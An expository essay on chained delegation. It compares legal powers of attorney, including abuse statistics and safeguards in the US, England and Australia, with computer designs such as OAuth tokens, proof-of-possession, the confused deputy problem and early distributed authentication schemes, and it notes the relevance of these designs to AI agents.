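# Earlier systems for chained delegation, from powers of attorney and SPKI certificates to grid proxy credentials

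## What a chain of delegation has to do

In delegation, one party, the principal, gives another party, the delegate, authority to act for it. For example, a man might sign a power of attorney so that his daughter can run his bank account, or a woman might let a phone app read her calendar. Often the delegate cannot do the whole task alone and passes part of it to somebody else, who may pass on a part again. Each handoff is a hop, and the ordered record of hops linking the acting party to the principal is a delegation chain. The relying party is the bank, server or other third party that must accept or refuse the acting party's request, often without having dealt with that party before.

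A power of attorney lets one person act for another, and the law had them long before computers existed. Engineers later built systems for the same purpose. SPKI/SDSI, designed in the 1990s, uses certificates that carry permissions. Scientists used X.509 proxy certificates on shared computing grids. Kerberos, a login system for company networks, has constrained delegation, and the web service standards WS-Trust and SAML also support delegation. Other tokens later replaced or revived these designs. Developers of AI agents now face the same problem, because these programs carry out tasks for people and may hand parts of them to other agents.

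### Ana's file

Ana keeps her files on a storage server. In the evening she asks a report service to prepare a sales report overnight, and goes to bed. At three in the morning the report service needs one of her files and calls a transfer service to fetch it. The storage server receives only a request from the transfer service for one of Ana's files, and it must decide whether to hand the file over.

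Grid computing engineers used a similar example. In *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Proxy Certificate Profile*, Tuecke, Welch and colleagues (2004) describe an engineer, Steve, who submits a batch of file transfers from his laptop and goes offline while a transfer service works through the queue after hours. The storage machines have no prior relationship with that service, so the service must show them that it has authority from Steve.

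The crudest solution is for Ana to give the report service her password, and for the report service to give it to the transfer service. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), which specifies a popular web standard for limited access, lists the problems with this. Both services must store the password for later use, typically in clear text, and a break-in at either exposes everything the password protects. Ana cannot restrict them to one file or one night. To cut off one service, she has to change the password, which cuts off all of them. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft successor, adds that people reuse passwords, so a leak at the report service may open Ana's accounts at unrelated companies.

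Sharing a password also makes actions hard to trace. The storage server logs a 3 a.m. login as Ana's whether it came from Ana, the report service, or a transfer service she has never heard of. If a file is missing afterward, the log doesn't show which of them was responsible.

### Signatures, certificates and tokens

Better arrangements use digital signatures. Ana has a pair of matching keys, a private one that she keeps secret and a public one that anyone may have. Her software computes a signature from a message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. According to *Digital Signatures*, an overview by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a signature gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the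 signature to an outsider as evidence of who signed, which is valuable in a later dispute. Ana could sign a note that the report service may read her sales file until six in the morning, and the storage server could check the note while she sleeps.

The check is reliable only if the storage server has Ana's real public key. A certificate is a signed record that ties a key to something else, originally a name. Loren Kohnfelder invented certificates in his 1978 bachelor's thesis at MIT (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999, *SPKI Certificate Theory*). Until then, the plan had been for everyone to look up keys in a central directory. Because the issuer signs each certificate, people could pass copies along, even through intermediaries they did not trust, instead of consulting the directory each time.

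X.509, the best-known certificate format, followed ten years later. Its designers meant it to control who could edit which entries in a planned worldwide directory, but the builders of an early secure email system adopted it as proof of identity. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) specifies the form used on the Internet.

The storage server needs more than proof of identity to decide whether to grant a request. Even a flawless certificate shows only that the caller holds the transfer service's key, not whether Ana asked for anything. Ellison and colleagues make the general point that programs almost never base a decision on a name alone. They use the name to look up some other fact about the keyholder and base the decision on that fact.

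OAuth puts the permission into the credential. The report service sends Ana to an authorization server, which the storage server's operator trusts. Ana logs in there and approves the request. The authorization server then issues the report service an access token, which Hardt defines as a string denoting a specific scope, lifetime and other attributes of access. The report service presents the token to the storage server and never learns Ana's password. Hardt's example is a printing service that collects a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site.

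An access token is often a JWT (JSON Web Token), a compact format for a set of statements, or "claims", such as whom the token concerns, who issued it, which server should accept it and when it expires. The issuer typically signs the whole set. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) explains that an access token represents a decision to delegate, whereas JWT is a format. People mistakenly use the two terms interchangeably, but an access token may use another format and a JWT may serve another purpose.

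Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The alternative, proof of possession, also checks that the presenter controls a secret key bound to the token. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, specifies one version. The client, here the report service, signs its request for a token, and the authorization server ties the token to the matching public key. With every later request, the client sends a fresh signature over the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the token. The storage server refuses the request if the key used to sign it does not match the key tied to the token.

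Fett and colleagues were responding to two problems with bearer tokens. Tokens had leaked through flaws in quite different layers of software, including Heartbleed, and a dishonest server can replay a token it has received against other servers. They acknowledge that their remedy does not stop malicious code running inside the client, which can use the client's key to produce genuine signatures.

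The choice between bearer and key-bound tokens also affects how authority passes along a chain. The report service can pass a bearer token to the transfer service by copying it, and copying leaves no mark on the token. The transfer service can't use the report service's key-bound token because it lacks the key, so the second hop needs its own credential. This makes the system harder to build, but issuing the new credential is a chance to narrow the authority and record the hop.

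### Passing authority on

The transfer service's own credential could identify only Ana, or it could identify Ana as the person for whom the request is made and the transfer service as the party making it. Jones and colleagues call the first arrangement impersonation. Within the limits of the token, the transfer service is indistinguishable from Ana, and the storage server's log contains only her name. They reserve the word delegation for the second arrangement, in which the delegate keeps its own identity.

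Limiting what a credential permits is separate from making its use traceable, and designers have often done one without the other. A token used for impersonation can be restricted to one file, for one hour and a single use, and still hide who used it. It is also possible for a token to record every party in detail while allowing the last of them to delete everything Ana owns.

Narrowing authority at a hop, so that the receiver can do no more than the giver, goes by the name of attenuation. Write A₀ for everything Ana may do on the storage server, A₁ for what she gives the report service, and A₂ for what the report service passes to the transfer service. Attenuation requires

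A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀.

Ana may read, change and delete all her files. The report service may read one folder until morning, and the transfer service may read one file in that folder for ten minutes. A relying party can ensure that no one in the chain has more authority than the party before them by taking the intersection of all the grants. If the report service writes "delete" into its grant to the transfer service, the transfer service still cannot delete the file, because Ana's grant to the report service did not include deletion.

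Restricting a delegated credential can considerably reduce the damage from a compromised service, though some damage is still possible. Tuecke and colleagues consider an attacker who takes over the service handling Steve's overnight transfers. If the service held Steve's full authority, the attacker could do anything Steve could. A restricted credential would still let the attacker read the files due for copying and replace the copies with bogus files, but not alter the originals or start computing jobs in Steve's name.

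OAuth attenuates access with a scope, a list of permitted kinds of access such as "read only". Hardt and colleagues let each authorization server choose which scopes to offer and leave enforcement to the server that holds the data. If the only scope offered is "read all files", no one in Ana's chain can use scopes to limit access to a single file.

Authority also has to end. The easy way is to put an expiry time in the credential, after which servers refuse it. Hardt and colleagues want access tokens to be short-lived so that a leaked one does less harm, and Jones and colleagues give an example of a token that lasts sixty seconds. Revocation, which cancels authority before it would expire, is harder because the relying party has to be told. X.509 has certificate revocation lists, which are published lists of cancelled certificates that the relying party must obtain and consult. In OAuth,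 the storage server can check each token with the authorization server as it arrives. If it checks only the token's signature and expiry time, it avoids that extra request but will go on accepting a token that Ana cancelled a minute ago.

It is hard to choose a token's lifetime for overnight work. A ten-minute token issued at bedtime will have expired by three in the morning, while a twelve-hour token gives a thief longer to use it. OAuth addresses this with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the report service shows only to the authorization server, in exchange for new short-lived access tokens of the same or narrower scope. The authorization server can cancel the refresh token whenever Ana withdraws her approval. Cancellation is harder in a chain, where a service may trade one token for another at the authorization server, as Jones and colleagues specify. Cancelling the first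 token does not generally cancel the second. An implementation may propagate the cancellation, but the specification does not require it.

That trade is an example of online delegation, in which each hop needs a central server. Offline delegation doesn't need one. The report service signs a new, narrower credential for the transfer service and attaches its own credential, and the storage server checks the signatures back to Ana. Tuecke and colleagues chose this approach for proxy certificates partly because grid programs constantly create new processes, and giving each one an identity takes less work without a third party. An online system stops when the central server is down, and every organisation in the chain must accept that server. But the server can refuse a hop and log it. With offline delegation, Ana may not find out that the transfer service exists until the storage server shows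 her its records.

### The confused deputy

A simpler design would have the storage server keep a list of approved transfer services and check only each caller's identity. The classic case against this design is Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes events that Hardy dates to about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX, where it also recorded statistics on how customers used the programming language. So that it could write those statistics, staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. The company's billing records were in SYSX too. One customer learned the billing file's name and told the compiler to send its debugging output there. Because the compiler had the license,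 the operating system allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Nobody forged an identity. The compiler made the request to write, and it had permission to write in SYSX. Checking the customer's identity instead would have saved the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its statistics, because customers had no right to change them. The compiler held authority from both the customer and the company, and its request to open a file did not indicate which it was using. A program that is led into using its own authority for someone not entitled to it has since been known as a confused deputy.

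Hardy goes through the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write in other directories, but customers had good reasons to want output there. It could refuse any file in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory, and it did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to change the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities before opening a file, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

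Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and authorizes its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, and a customer without access to the billing file could not provide a capability for it. Hardy had an interest in this remedy, since he worked for Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system was built on capabilities, and he calls the story only "nearly true". His argument still holds, because it depends on the compiler's two sources of authority, not on the details he changed.

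The same problem can arise with Ana's files. Suppose the transfer service works for thousands of customers, so the storage server's operator has given it standing permission to read everyone's files. Ben, another customer, asks the service to fetch Ana's file by name. The storage server checks that the request comes from the transfer service and releases the file. To prevent this, the request has to carry Ben's authority, which doesn't cover Ana's file. Tokens help only if the transfer service uses the token of the customer making the request. If it keeps Ana's token from an earlier job and picks tokens by file name, it will use hers and Ben will still get the file.

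### Five questions

Any system for chained delegation has to settle the following points, whether it runs on paper or on cryptography.

1. Who may add a hop? Ana chose the report service. The report service chose the transfer service, and she may or may not have allowed it to choose anyone.
2. What narrows the authority? The limit may be a list of files, a time, a purpose or a maximum number of hops. Some systems have no means of expressing a limit at all, and then every delegate receives whatever the principal has.
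3. Who enforces the narrowing? The storage server can check every grant in the chain, or a central server can refuse to issue anything too broad. Failing both, the limit is a request for good behaviour, and a compromised transfer service will ignore it.
4. How can someone cancel the authority? It matters who can do so, how soon the storage server finds out, and whether cancelling the report service's authority also stops the transfer service.
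5. What record shows who acted for whom? A log entry with only Ana's name in it is no help to her in the morning. A better record includes the report service and the transfer service in their order, in a form that neither could have invented, and it reaches the storage server in time to affect the decision.

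## Powers of attorney, their abuse and the safeguards

The delegate under a power of attorney is called the attorney, who is usually a relative and need not be a lawyer. A widow might sign a power of attorney so that her son can pay her bills if her memory fails. The clerk at her bank then deals with the son and the document, and may never meet her. Whatever the attorney does within the power binds the principal, here the widow, as if she had done it herself.

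Each American state has its own law on powers of attorney. The main model for these laws is the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body of lawyers, judges and legislators that drafts statutes for the states to enact. The Act calls the attorney an "agent" because the public confused the older term, "attorney in fact", with "attorney at law".

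### Permission to delegate

Under the common law, the rules that courts built up case by case, an attorney could pass on authority only with the principal's permission. The Latin maxim is *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate cannot delegate". The reason is that a father who appoints his daughter, for example, has judged her honesty and good sense, but not those of the friend she might ask to take over while she travels.

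The Uniform Act keeps this rule. Section 201(a) lists eight acts, one of them optional for the states, that an attorney may perform only if the power expressly grants the authority. The fifth is delegating authority, and others include making gifts, creating or revoking a trust, and changing who receives money on the principal's death. The drafters singled out these acts because they put the principal's property and plans for inheritance at risk. A clause granting authority to do everything the principal could do does not cover them. On the Act's optional form, the principal reads a warning and then initials each of these acts that the attorney may perform.

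Under the Act, the attorney may add a hop if the principal agreed to it in the document. The Delaware Code (2023) is stricter, since the express grant covers delegation only when every successor attorney has died, resigned or otherwise become unavailable.

Hiring help does not count as delegating. Unless the power says otherwise, an attorney may engage lawyers, accountants and other advisers. When an accountant fills in the father's tax return, the daughter still makes the decisions. Hiring a discretionary investment manager is closer to delegating, because the manager chooses investments without asking each time, but the Act's list of permitted advisers includes such managers.

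If the father has allowed delegation and the daughter hands her authority to her cousin for the summer, the cousin is also an "agent" under the Act. Once he accepts, he owes the father the same basic duties as she does. The daughter is not liable for his mistakes if she selected and monitored him with care, competence and diligence. If the cousin loses the money despite her care, the father may have a claim only against the cousin, whom he did not choose.

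The drafters think most principals should name one attorney and one or more successors, and perhaps let the attorney delegate during a temporary absence. They are wary of appointing two attorneys at once, because the two may act inconsistently or fight for control of an incapacitated principal. A successor receives all of the first attorney's authority unless the power of attorney limits it. The drafters give the example of authority to make gifts, which may suit a wife but not the adult child who succeeds her. The principal has to anticipate this and limit the child's authority when signing, perhaps decades before the child takes over.

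### How powers became durable

Under a second common-law rule, according to Hook and Johnson (2009) in *The Virginia Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, an attorney's authority ended when the principal lost mental capacity. An attorney therefore only ever had authority from somebody who could, in principle, check on them. But the rule made the document useless for the widow with the failing memory, because her son lost his authority just when he needed it. The family then had to ask a court to appoint a guardian or conservator to manage her affairs.

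Virginia was the first state to change this, in 1954. Its statute let the authority continue after incapacity if the document expressly said so. Lawyers call such a power durable. The Uniform Probate Code of 1969 and a uniform act on durable powers in 1979 spread the idea, and by 2009 all fifty states and the District of Columbia had such statutes. The 2006 Act reversed the presumption, so that a power is now durable unless it expressly ends on incapacity. Its drafters assumed that most people would rather have a durable power than risk guardianship. Hook and Johnson, who practised elder law in Virginia, still advised stating in the document that the power is durable.

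The change solved the widow's problem but removed the person best placed to notice misuse, the widow herself. While she has capacity, she can read her bank statements, question her son and revoke the power. Once she loses capacity, she cannot reliably check the statements or question him, and she cannot revoke the power at all. *Powers of attorney and financial abuse of older people in Australia*, a 2020 guide from the Australian Institute of Family Studies, notes the same limit in Australian law, where other people must go to a tribunal to have the appointment reviewed or revoked.

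Under the Uniform Act, a power of attorney without an end date remains valid however long ago the principal signed it. A photocopy generally has the same effect as the original, so getting the original back does not cancel the power. Revocation has no effect on an attorney or a bank that acts in good faith without actually knowing of it. The principal's death ends the power, but it does not undo a payment that the bank made before learning of the death.

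An attorney's authority still ends automatically in a few cases. By default, a husband or wife acting as attorney loses authority as soon as either spouse files for divorce, annulment or legal separation. A principal can also delay the start with a "springing" power, which takes effect only on a future event such as incapacity. If the principal has named nobody to determine incapacity, a physician or psychologist can certify it. A springing power protects principals while they are well, but once it takes effect, the attorney has the same authority and the same lack of supervision as under any other durable power.

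The 2006 Act also protects the attorney's position against a later guardian. Under the 1979 Act, a court-appointed guardian or conservator could revoke the power as the principal once could. Now only the court can limit, suspend or end it. The change was meant to respect the principal's original choice, but a guardian who distrusts the attorney now has to persuade a judge.

### What the abuse figures count

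Estimates of financial abuse rarely count the abuse of powers of attorney separately. Hafemeister (2003), in *Financial Abuse of the Elderly in Domestic Settings*, reviewed the American research for a National Academies volume on the mistreatment of older people. He covered abuse in private homes by relatives, friends and carers, but not abuse in nursing homes or fraud by strangers. He found little empirical research and much commentary that relied on anecdotes or on studies of other kinds of abuse. Only two of the fifteen typical financial abuses he lists mention powers of attorney: getting somebody to sign one through deception or pressure, and using one for purposes beyond those the principal intended.

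The National Elder Abuse Incidence Study, the largest American study in his review, estimated that nearly half a million people aged 60 and over were abused or neglected at home in 1996, and that about five incidents went unreported for each one reported. Adult protective services, the state agencies that receive reports of abuse, substantiated 115,110 reports that year. Financial exploitation made up 18.6 percent of these, or 30.2 percent excluding self-neglect. It ranked behind neglect and emotional abuse but ahead of physical abuse.

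The same study's results differed depending on who reported the cases. Women were 63 percent of the victims of financial abuse in the agencies' reports, but 91.8 percent in reports from "sentinels", people outside the agencies who watched for cases. The agencies' figures suggested that nearly half of the victims were 80 or older, while the sentinels' figures suggested that about a quarter were. Other researchers have questioned the study's methods, and Hafemeister found methodological limits in virtually all research on elder abuse.

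State and local studies tended to find more financial abuse. Choi and Mayer examined protective-service cases in upstate New York from 1992 to 1997 that had led to state intervention, and found that 38.4 percent involved financial exploitation. A California review of reports from 1987 found "fiduciary abuse" in 41.5 percent. In one upstate New York county, a study of exploitation reports from 1989 to 1996 found that victims were 78 years old on average and that two-thirds lived alone. These samples include only reported cases. Definitions also differ by state. Some states require deception or pressure, some require that the abuser gained something, and others include careless management.

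The percentages therefore measure how often money was involved when an agency recorded abuse, not the share of attorneys who steal. A grandson who borrows a bank card without asking, a carer who forges a cheque and an attorney who empties an account can all appear under one heading. Hafemeister also describes cases in which a relative first gives helpful financial advice, takes more control as the older person declines, and eventually takes the money. With a durable power, there may be no single date on which honest management became theft.

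The gap remained ten years later, when *Addressing Power of Attorney Abuse*, a study by Keilitz, Hannaford-Agor and Hann for the National Center for State Courts, reported that most criminal justice agencies did not separate financial crimes against older people from those against other adults, let alone identify those involving a power of attorney. One of the few estimates it cites, from Utah, put annual losses from all financial exploitation of older people at between $68 million and $300 million, depending on the assumed number of unreported cases.

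England and Wales have better administrative records, because a public body, the Office of the Public Guardian, registers powers of attorney and investigates complaints. *Financial abuse on the rise* (Caldwell, 2019) reported that the office opened 2,883 investigations in 2018/19, up from 1,871 the year before. It also made 721 applications, up from 465, for attorneys to be censured or removed by the Court of Protection, which handles the affairs of people without capacity. Improper gifts were one of the main reasons. The *OPG annual report and accounts 2023 to 2024* recorded 3,647 investigations, up from 2,849 the year before. The caseload kept growing in 2024–25, when the office missed its target of completing investigations within 70 working days.

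The office also supervises deputies, whom the court appoints for people who made no power of attorney, so an investigation counted in these totals may not concern an attorney. An investigation also doesn't mean that anyone did wrong. *Investigations at OPG* (dquill, 2026), a post on the office's blog, reports that staff handled more than 11,000 concerns in the previous year, of which only about a third fell within the office's legal powers. For comparison, the *Safeguarding adults England 2024 to 2025 statistical commentary* estimates that local authorities in England alone received 640,240 concerns about all kinds of abuse of adults. Financial abuse by attorneys is a small part of these.

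Peter King, a lawyer whose firm obtained the 2018/19 figures, called them "likely just the tip of the iceberg". He pointed out that legal actions against attorneys had risen by 55 percent while applications to register powers had risen by only 6 percent. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because an attorney can misuse any power still in force, including one from years earlier, and the number in force grows every year even if new applications stay flat. A fair rate would divide the number of legal actions by the number of powers in force.

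Police figures come closer to isolating abuse by attorneys. Report Fraud's *Trusted family members, friends, and carers stole £51 million from pensioners* covers 3,812 reports to British police of "fraud by abuse of position" in 2025/26, with reported losses of £93.8 million. Misuse of a power of attorney accounted for 764 of the reports (a fifth) and £34.6 million of the losses (more than a third). These cases averaged about £45,000 per report, against about £19,000 for the rest. A few very large cases could account for much of the difference, but some difference is to be expected, because a power of attorney can give access to all of a person's accounts at once, while a stolen card gives access to one. The figures are based on allegations and leave out undiscovered thefts.

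AIFS found in April 2020 that Australia had no national data on how common financial abuse of older people was. It relied on data from helplines in Victoria and Queensland, where financial abuse was the most common form of elder abuse reported and a son or daughter was the most likely abuser. Helpline callers are not a representative sample of the population, and they may be quicker to report missing money than neglect or insults. Here too, financial abuse covers more than the misuse of powers of attorney.

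### Duties, accounts and courts

The Uniform Act sets duties for attorneys and relies on somebody to complain about breaches rather than on routine checks. Whatever the document says, every attorney must act in good faith, stay within the authority granted, and do what the principal would reasonably expect or, if that is unknown, what is in the principal's best interest. Other duties, including loyalty, ordinary care and keeping records of all money received and spent, apply unless the principal removes them. The document can also excuse the attorney from liability for breaches of duty, unless they are dishonest, reckless or improperly motivated.

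The strict common-law duty of loyalty required an attorney to act solely for the principal's benefit. The Act is more relaxed, because most attorneys are relatives who may own property with the principal or expect to inherit it. An attorney who acts with care and diligence in the principal's best interest is not liable merely because he also benefits. However, an attorney who is not the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant cannot give the principal's property to himself or his dependants, even with permission to make gifts, unless the document also allows that. This restriction is a reasonable guess at what most principals want, but it does not guard against theft by sons and daughters, who stood out in the Australian helpline data.

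Mondaq's *Enduring Powers Of Attorney* explains that Queensland's statute, by contrast, bars attorneys from transactions in which their duty conflicts, or may conflict, with their own interests or those of their relatives and associates, unless the power expressly authorizes the transaction or a tribunal approves it. A daughter acting as her mother's attorney would need that authorization or approval before buying her mother's car at a good price.

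Under the Uniform Act, the attorney must show the accounts if asked by the principal, a guardian or other fiduciary, a government agency that protects the principal's welfare, or, after the principal's death, the representative of the estate. A court can also order the attorney to show them. The attorney has thirty days to comply or explain a delay, and thirty more if the explanation is sound. The drafters kept the list of people who can ask short to protect the principal's financial privacy, so it leaves out a daughter who suspects that her sister is misusing the power.

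The second daughter can go to court instead. Many more people may ask a judge to review an attorney's conduct, including the principal's spouse, parents, descendants, likely heirs and caregiver, anyone else who shows enough interest in the principal's welfare, and a bank that has received the power. A principal who still has capacity can have the case dismissed. According to the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, such a petition may in many circumstances be the only way to detect and stop abuse of a principal who has lost capacity.

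This depends on somebody noticing the abuse. Keilitz and her co-authors describe how an attorney can use up everything the principal owns before a relative or friend becomes suspicious. An attorney who breaks the rules must restore the property to its former value and repay any legal fees taken from the principal's funds, but a judgment is of little use if the attorney has spent the money. For cases that reach court, Keilitz and her co-authors recommended standard forms for attorneys' accounts, limits on extensions of time for filing them, and training for judges in recognizing exploitation.

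### Certificates and registration

Other safeguards apply before the attorney can act. The simplest is a witness. The Uniform Act requires the principal's signature and encourages, but does not require, acknowledgment before a notary. The law presumes that an acknowledged signature is genuine. A notary's stamp is evidence of who signed, but poor evidence that the signer understood the document or was free of pressure. Nevada therefore added a requirement when it adopted the Act. Hook and Johnson report that a principal who lives in a hospital, assisted living facility or skilled nursing facility needs a certificate of competency from a physician, psychologist or psychiatrist.

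Since 2007, the document for planning ahead in England and Wales has been the lasting power of attorney, which has one version for property and money and another for health and welfare. In every case, a certificate provider must confirm that the principal understands the power and that nobody has used fraud or undue pressure to obtain it. The provider can be someone who knows the principal personally or someone with relevant professional skills. King complained in 2019 that the first option weakened the check from the start, because a friend with no training could certify the principal's understanding.

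Certification by a professional can also fail as a safeguard. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR, HR and MH* reports a 2026 judgment about Robert Cornford, an estate planner who had certified powers for three clients. He had received a five-year sentence for fraudulent trading in 2013 and did not tell the clients. He had 33.5 hours of training in estate planning. He checked whether one client was under pressure only by asking the client, with relatives nearby. The judge held that he could not reasonably have considered himself competent to certify, and she cancelled all six of the clients' powers. Another 24 matters were on hold pending the decision.

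She also examined the order of signatures. The principal must sign first, then the certificate provider, then the attorneys, so that the provider certifies a document the principal has already signed. Cornford gave clients stickers marked "Do Not Date" and had the dates filled in after everyone had signed, so the judge could not be satisfied that anyone had followed the correct order. A form completed this way can look regular. The check depended on Cornford's word, and clients could not easily tell how reliable it was. In the judge's view, Cornford had a duty to be reasonable about his own competence, and clients could rely on what he told them.

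After a lasting power of attorney is signed, the attorney cannot use it until the Office of the Public Guardian has registered it. Registration gives the office a record of who holds authority over whom, somewhere to direct complaints, and a chance to reject defective forms. It does not show the office what the attorney later does with the donor's money.

Parliament passed the Powers of Attorney Act 2023 to allow a digital process alongside the paper one and to add identity checks to registration, leaving much of the detail to later regulations. Identity checks can catch a nephew who applies in his aunt's name without her knowledge, but they do not stop a nephew she did appoint from later stealing from her.

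Australia has no single system to digitize, because the states and territories each have their own laws and use different names for the documents. The Australian Institute of Family Studies reported in 2020 that the federal government was exploring a consistent legal framework and the feasibility of a national register where people could verify powers of attorney. It is unclear how far the register had progressed by 2026. Ubank, an Australian online bank, tells customers to email a certified copy of the power, with a signed statement on every page that it matches the original. The bank then reviews the document and checks the attorney's identity. A certified copy shows what the power said when it was copied, but not whether the principal has since revoked it. An up-to-date register could show a revocation, provided that the principal reported it and the bank checked the register.

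### Why banks refuse valid powers

A bank may turn away even an honest attorney with a valid document. It loses little by doing so, but if it pays out on a forged or cancelled power, the principal may demand the money back.

In 2002, before the commissioners drafted the Uniform Act, a national survey of lawyers about such refusals drew 371 responses from 44 jurisdictions. It went to bar association sections, elder law groups and specialists in trusts and estates. Sixty-three percent of respondents reported occasional difficulty getting others to accept powers of attorney, and 17 percent reported frequent difficulty. These figures reflect lawyers' impressions, and lawyers hear more about transactions that go wrong. The survey did not measure what share of powers banks refuse, and some refusals may have been justified.

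Under the Uniform Act, a bank that accepts a notarized power in good faith, without actual knowledge of a problem, may treat it as genuine and still in force without investigating. If it has doubts, it can ask the attorney to certify the facts under penalty of perjury, or ask for a translation or a lawyer's opinion. Under the broader of two versions that states can choose from, the bank must accept a notarized power or make such a request within seven business days. If it makes a request, it must accept the power within five business days of receiving what it asked for. It cannot insist on its own form. If a bank wrongly refuses a power, a court can order it to accept the power and pay the other side's legal fees. The narrower version applies these penalties only when the refused power is on the statutory form or an equivalent military form.

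If someone mistakenly accepts a revoked power of attorney, the principal bears the loss. When the bank employee handling a transaction doesn't know about the revocation, the Act protects the whole bank, even if the principal had phoned a colleague in another branch to report it. To be safe, the principal has to make sure the news reaches whichever employee the attorney deals with next. In computing terms, the Act lets the relying party work without checking for revocation.

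The bank may still refuse in several cases. It may refuse if it honestly believes that the power is invalid or does not cover the request, even after the attorney has certified the facts. This exception is broad enough that a cautious bank could still turn away many honest attorneys. The bank may also refuse if it has reported suspected abuse to adult protective services, or knows that somebody else has. This exception lets a suspicious clerk stop a payment without exposing the bank to the penalty.

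Some banks accept powers but limit what attorneys can do. Ubank does not let attorneys open new accounts or use its app or internet banking, so they have to telephone instead. It presents these limits as protection against fraud and financial abuse. It also cannot accept powers that appoint attorneys "jointly only", meaning that they must act together. A principal may have chosen that arrangement so that one child could not take money without the other's agreement. The American drafters had met a related problem, because businesses were reluctant to deal with only one of several named attorneys. Their default lets each attorney act alone, which makes the power easier to use but does not require a second signature.

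### Cheap powers or closely checked ones

Supporters of light regulation compare powers of attorney with guardianship, the likely alternative. Keilitz and colleagues interviewed sixteen experts, including judges, elder law attorneys, officials and members of the Uniform Act's drafting committee. The consensus was that measures against abuse should keep powers of attorney cheap, easy to obtain and out of court, because guardianship is more expensive, intrusive and cumbersome. The researchers found the experts by asking each one to recommend others, a method that tends to collect people who know and agree with one another. The argument does not depend on this consensus, however. If having to provide a doctor's certificate, a registration fee and yearly accounts leads a widow to put off signing, her son may have to ask a court for authority she would gladly have given him.

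Critics respond that powers of attorney are easy to abuse for the same reasons they are convenient. In much of the United States, creating one takes only a signature and a notary, and free forms let people do it without legal advice. Caldwell notes that the authorities scrutinize a court-appointed deputy or guardian more closely, though the appointee may not be the person the principal would have chosen. That scrutiny does not prevent all abuse, since Hafemeister's list of abuses includes misuse of conservatorships and trusts.

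The two camps overlap. In the 2002 survey, more than 70 percent of the lawyers wanted safeguards against abusive attorneys, and more than 70 percent wanted sanctions for refusing valid powers. When Virginia's legislature took up the Uniform Act in 2009, the state's bankers' association and AARP, which represents older Americans, both supported it. The compromise frees banks from investigating and relies on narrow grants, duties and lawsuits to restrain attorneys. It works better for principals with watchful relatives than for those who live alone, as two-thirds of the exploited people in the New York county study did.

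Researchers cannot easily test whether any of these safeguards reduces theft. American agencies lack a count of abuse by attorneys that would let researchers compare a state before and after it changes its law. In England and Wales, investigations could rise because attorneys are stealing more, because more powers of attorney are in force, or because more relatives know where to complain.

Figures from England and Wales provide a little more evidence on whether formalities put people off. Both a certificate and registration are required there, yet applications rose from 525,915 in 2015 to 810,275 in 2018, so the requirements did not stop large numbers of people from making powers. But dementia was driving up demand over the same years, and applications might have grown faster under lighter rules.

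## The first designs for delegation between computers, 1988 to 1993

In the 1980s, servers began to receive requests from machines that claimed to act for somebody else, the same problem that banks have with powers of attorney. On a single shared computer this had been easy, because the operating system started every program and kept track of which user was responsible for it. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) list reasons why it is harder on a network. A request may pass through several machines that the server does not trust equally. Different organisations register their own users, and connections are secured in different ways. Some machines may be down when the server needs to check something.

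*Proxy-Based Authorization and Accounting for Distributed Systems* (Neuman, 1993) describes an early scheme, proposed by Paul Karger in 1985, that resembled password sharing. A server kept track of special passwords created when a user logged in. The user's computer passed these to other systems so that they could act for the user. The scheme relied on secure connections to protect the passwords from eavesdroppers.

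### Sollins's cascaded authentication

In *Cascaded Authentication* (1988), Karen Sollins, a computer scientist at MIT, proposed a way to pass authority along a chain, designed to work between parties that did not fully trust one another. Her *Submission to the European SIGOPS Workshop, 1988* describes the underlying conflict between organisations' need to cooperate and their desire to keep their autonomy and their own policies.

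In her scheme, each intermediary adds a signed statement to the credentials it received, and the statement can impose further restrictions. Ana's credentials might let the report service read her sales folder. The report service would add a statement allowing the transfer service to read only one file in that folder. The storage server must check that the statements are genuine and that the request satisfies every restriction in them.

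The storage server cannot do this alone. As Neuman points out, it has to contact an authentication server to verify the chain.

### Delegation at login

Engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker, wanted to avoid this dependence. Their paper, *The Digital Distributed System Security Architecture* (Gasser, Goldstein and colleagues, 1989), described a design for networks without a central authority, where each machine had to treat the others as potentially hostile.

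In this design, Ana logs in by putting a smart card into a reader and typing a PIN. The card holds her private key and signs a delegation certificate, which states that her workstation may act for her. The workstation shows the certificate to any remote service it uses. If that service needs another machine, it delegates to that machine without involving the card again.

Gasser and colleagues decided against letting users restrict a delegation to particular files. They argued that useful restrictions depend too much on the application for a general security design to specify them. Instead, users would log in under a role. If Ana logged in as "Ana, report reader", her delegates could open only the files whose access lists named that role.

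They also wanted the authority to end when the user logged out. A properly working machine would then destroy any secret key it had made for the delegation and tell the other machines to stop honouring the delegation. In case a machine failed to do so, every delegation had a time limit, and it could be renewed only if the smart card was still in the reader.

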